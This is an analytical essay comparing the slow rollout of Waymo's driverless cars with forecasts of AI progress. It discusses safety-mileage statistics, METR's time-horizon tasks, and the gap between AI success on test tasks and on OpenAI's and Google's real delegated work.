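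Remote assistance lets a company offer rides before its cars can handle every case. Waymo's California cars made 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026. Even if each stop took ten minutes of someone's time, an average of only 12 people would be helping at any moment. But many cars can need help at the same time. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested help at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and some cars blocked the road.

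Companies can also leave out difficult places and conditions. Waymo offers rides only inside defined areas, which it enlarges in steps. In October 2026, it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Earlier that year, it had stopped using motorways for more than two months.

Driving everywhere is much harder. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood bet John Carmack $10,000 that cars able to drive themselves in all conditions would not be commercially available in major cities by January 2030. Waymo's current service would not meet the bet's definition of a self-driving car.

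### How many miles count as proof

A company also has to show that its cars are safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving this would take. If a car has a chance F of causing a death in any given mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a company has to drive so far that a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a death. For a confidence level C, the number of miles is

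n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

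Exponential growth greatly shortens these times. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months and would take 57 years to cover 11 billion. If its mileage doubled every year, it would cover 11 billion in a little over five years. Its mileage in California nearly doubled in the year to September 2026.

However, a company gets this evidence only after it has started carrying passengers. When Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020, it published data on about 6 million miles of driving there, roughly 2% of the 275 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a low death rate before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as they learned more.

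Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is also difficult. The national death rate includes motorcycles and rural roads, while Waymo mostly drives in cities. Human driving has become safer, with deaths per mile falling by 37% between 1994 and 2013. Each time a company updates its software, the miles it has already driven become weaker evidence of how safe its current cars are.

Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes about 161 million miles, which Waymo now drives in ten months. Some people think the evidence already justifies expanding quickly. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes a neurosurgeon's article that compares the situation to a medical trial in which the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical.

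### Whether reliability improved exponentially

The best-known measure of progress is the disengagement, when the safety driver of a test car takes over or the software hands back control. California requires companies to report disengagements every year. Waymo, which was still part of Google in the first row, reported these:

| Year to November | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
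|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,000 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | about 13,200 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 7,965 |

From 2015 to 2020, the distance Waymo's cars drove between disengagements doubled about every 13 months. Including 2021 lengthens the doubling time to 27 months, because the distance fell by a factor of nearly four that year. The cars probably did not become that much less reliable in a year. In 2021 Waymo was preparing a service in San Francisco, where the streets are much busier than in the suburbs.

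Disengagement counts have other flaws. Companies decide which takeovers meet the state's definition, and a cautious safety driver takes over more often. The 2020 figure is based on only 21 events, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement. The counts also leave out cars without a safety driver, which matter most for a taxi service.

Crash data avoid some of these problems. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable figures, according to Hubbard. The rate in the previous quarter was about 10.3. California counts any contact, however minor. A rise in miles without passengers could explain part of the fall, but collisions per ride also fell, by 29%. Requests for remote assistance, however, were 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters.

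Over a longer period, Waymo's safety advantage has been fairly steady. Waymo reported an injury crash rate 85% below that of human drivers after 7 million driverless miles in 2023, and about 80% below after 127 million in 2025. El Español also reports that the advantage has not shrunk as the service has grown.

None of this shows exponential improvement in safety, but the figures may understate how much there was. Once Waymo's cars were safe enough, the company used further improvements to enter busier cities and faster roads, which would keep the crash rate from falling. Crash rates tracked over time on the same streets in the same conditions would be a better test.

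Waymo's paid rides grew exponentially for a while, from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 100,000 in August 2024, doubling every four and a half months. Growth has since slowed, at least in California, where rides rose by 50% in the year to September 2026. At that rate they double about every 20 months.

### Learned driving systems

Early driverless cars relied heavily on rules written by engineers. Newer systems learn more of the task from data, and some use a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, discusses this approach in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve also uses models that recombine recorded driving into new scenes, meant to help a car handle situations it has never met. If this works, one improvement could fix many rare failures. Waymo has been adding generative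 AI to its older methods, as its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explains in a16z's *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver*.

Waymo's expansion fits the idea that learned systems make it easier to expand to new places. It opened in five metropolitan areas in its first five years and in eight more during the first nine months of 2026. But Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026 and could learn from its earlier launches, so the faster pace doesn't show how much the newer methods helped.

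A single driver's record is weaker evidence. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports on an owner known for long-distance trips. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 20,000 miles without an intervention shows only that the car needs fewer than about one intervention per 6,700 miles. Even that overstates the car's reliability, because news outlets pick the best result among many drivers.

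### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Rare cases were only one cause of the delay. University teams with small budgets did most of the work before 2009, and the equipment and software in the 1995 car cost about $20,000. The wait was long partly because little effort went into the problem. Spending on general-purpose AI, by contrast, has grown quickly for years. Later, Uber and Ford gave up their projects, and Christiano thinks the pandemic set ride-hailing back. Christiano also wrote in 2023 that the technology and regulation were mature enough for deployment, which made the date of a ten-city service depend heavily on chance.

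Hardware was another limit. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a driving system has to run on a small, efficient computer inside the car, so developers could not simply make its neural network much larger. AI systems for office work can run in data centres, which allow much larger networks.

Driving also tolerates fewer mistakes than most tasks. Christiano argues that most driving is easy and the main difficulty is avoiding errors in rare, dangerous moments. Programmers can test their code and reconsider, so he sees little reason to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it held back driverless cars. Office tasks that are hard to undo, such as changing a live database, are more like driving.

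Christiano still thinks one lesson applies to machine learning in general, which is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than benchmark scores suggest. But driving is a single example, and critics chose it partly because it took so long. Waymo also didn't have to eliminate every hard case before people could use its cars. A company automating office work could similarly start with familiar cases and send the rest to its staff, provided the AI recognises when it needs help.

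## From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program to score the result. Much office work has neither, and AIs will probably take over such work last. Forecasters can adjust for AIs doing worse at ordinary work than at test tasks, as long as AIs improve about as fast at both. If AIs improve more slowly at ordinary work, a forecast based on test tasks becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

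### Messy tasks in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in 2025. They listed 16 features that make real work messier than a test, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the task, and scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks against the list. Among tasks of the same length, AIs did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

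Transcripts of the runs gave some idea of why messy tasks are hard. AIs struggled when they got no clear feedback on their progress and when they had to look for information they hadn't been given.

This is good evidence that moderate messiness lowers AI performance without changing its growth rate. The evidence covers a limited range, though, because a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out much slower progress on the full set of tasks in a software engineer's job.

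Their data also end in early 2025. Companies have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Progress on test tasks may therefore have sped up more than progress on other work, as Epoch AI warned.

### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, AIs designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

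The AIs had still improved at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model could presumably meet that bar without being useful to METR's own staff.

These ratings rank the models but have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons on checkable tasks grow about tenfold in a year. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could represent that much progress or far less. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

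### What OpenAI's researchers delegated

AI companies can also look at how their own staff use AI. OpenAI's researchers give much of their work to coding agents, and the company has estimated how often the agents finish it without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from OpenAI's November report:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
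|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Nobody timed people on these tasks. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, explains how the company made an earlier set of estimates. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and task length was an estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed some of the work that is hardest to check. The company updated its method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

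The 35% success rate is a strict measure because it counts only tasks completed without intervention. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks when successes with some human help are included.

Agents can be valuable at these success rates. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep using the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and researchers still complained about the agents' judgment.

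The success rates also leave out work that people did not delegate to the agents. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output in OpenAI's September data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that can be specified as a task, and people to keep the essential but hard-to-define work in between. If he is right, even a perfect success rate on delegated tasks would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

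### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AIs can do at work. The comparison has several steps:

1. Estimate the 80% horizon on real work from OpenAI's report, and do the same for Google from data published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.
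2. Estimate the 80% horizon that the same models would have on METR's tasks, by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours.
3. Divide the second figure by the first. The test horizon is 33 times as long as the work horizon at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google.
4. Repeat the comparison with the best model of any company on 1 September 2026, which has an estimated test horizon of 26.7 hours. The ratios rise to 133 and 177.
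5. Compare how fast the two horizons grew. Naam found that OpenAI's work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the test trend predicts.

Naam also compared the work horizons with the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose forecasts were over 100 times too high for both companies. We can't infer much about METR's tests from this, because the scenario assumed faster growth than METR had measured.

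The success rates in the table above are a rough check on the first step. The check assumes that success falls with task length along METR's logistic curve, and that the two groups of tasks last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their limits. The October figures then give a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes.

### How much of the gap is real

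The conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index is a weak point, which Naam acknowledges among the objections. It gives September's best model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. But in November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, which is equivalent to roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%. The ratio of 133 is therefore probably several times too high. The ratio of 33 is more plausible because it implies a test horizon of about 6.6 hours, within that range.

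OpenAI and METR may also count hours differently. METR's hours come from contractors new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own engineers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take 10 to 36 hours by METR's standard. Correcting for this would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Much of the gap would then come from how METR defines an hour rather than from AIs failing outside tests.

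Some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because a researcher asked for a result the data cannot provide. Like faulty test tasks, these lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. Even if 35% were impossible, it would be less than two hours. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

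Another objection is that people delegate harder work as models improve, so success rates would rise more slowly than the models' ability. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. But researchers may also learn which tasks agents are good at, which would make progress look faster than it is. The use of agents to monitor training runs had grown notably, and monitoring was the work agents did best in the later data.

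A change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate considerably, even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, and agents succeed at 79% of the first kind and 25% of the second. If the first kind grows from a quarter of all tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 52%. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain OpenAI's gains.

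OpenAI may also not represent the frontier. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, but nostalgebraist argues that it is now faster than OpenAI's. Comparing OpenAI's work horizon with the industry's best test results therefore mixes the difference between tests and work with the difference between companies. Naam's ratio of 33 avoids this because it uses the same models for both tests and work.

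Google's similar result makes it less likely that the gap is specific to OpenAI. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot check whether its models do much better at real work.

Naam is therefore right that a company should not expect AIs to complete its staff's tasks at the lengths shown on METR's chart. A gap of tens of times is plausible at 80% success if task length is measured by how long the work takes people who know it. The ratios above 100 are much less reliable, and the data do not show how much of the gap is due to real work being messier.

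### A constant gap and a widening one

A large gap matters less to a forecast than whether it is growing. Suppose the 80% horizon is 6.4 hours on tests and 12 minutes at work, a gap of 32 times, or five doublings. The test horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows when each horizon reaches a given length if the work horizon grows at the same pace, and if it takes twice as long to double:

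| Task length | On tests | At work, doubling every 3.6 months | At work, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 hours | now | 18 months | 36 months |
| 51 hours | 11 months | 29 months | 58 months |
| 410 hours | 22 months | 40 months | 79 months |

If both horizons grow at the same pace, the work horizon stays 18 months behind, and a forecaster who knows the delay can add it to every date. If the work horizon grows at half the pace, the delay is three years for 6.4-hour tasks and almost five years for 410-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length adds another 3.6 months. The gap between the two horizons then grows from 32-fold to over 1,000-fold in three years.

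OpenAI's figures also give a rough growth rate. With the same curve, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months. This seems to support Naam's claim that reliable work is improving slowly.

But the 80% horizon is very sensitive to small errors, because both October success rates are far below 80%. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the estimated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and its doubling time would be less than eight months. Success rates for tasks that take people a few minutes would give a much better estimate. Naam's comparison of growth also covers only about four months, in which even the test horizon should have slightly more than doubled.

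The 50% horizon is less sensitive to such errors, and its growth is closer to the test trend. If the doubling times of 5 months at work and 3.6 months on tests are exact, the gap doubles about every 13 months. But the work horizon would have matched the test trend if agents had succeeded in October at about 52% of the tasks in one group instead of 46%, and 41% in the other instead of 35%. In the example with two kinds of work, moving 11% of the tasks from one kind to the other also changes the success rate by about 6 percentage points.

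ErnestScribbler found that on METR's tests, the growth rate is better established than the level. For OpenAI's work, by contrast, there is fairly strong evidence of a large gap but only weak evidence that it is widening. METR's messiness comparison favours a roughly constant gap, as does its finding that horizons in other domains grew at similar rates from much lower levels. But both results are mostly about checkable tasks, and the faster growth since 2024 may have changed the pattern.

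For well-defined technical work, a roughly constant gap is therefore slightly more likely than one that widens quickly. If the gap stays at 33 times, it would delay the forecast by about a year and a half at the pace of late 2026, or almost three years at METR's original pace. For work that depends on judgment, such as deciding which research to pursue, no measured growth rate supports either view. OpenAI could get better evidence for the work it delegates by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, so that changes in what people delegate wouldn't affect the results.
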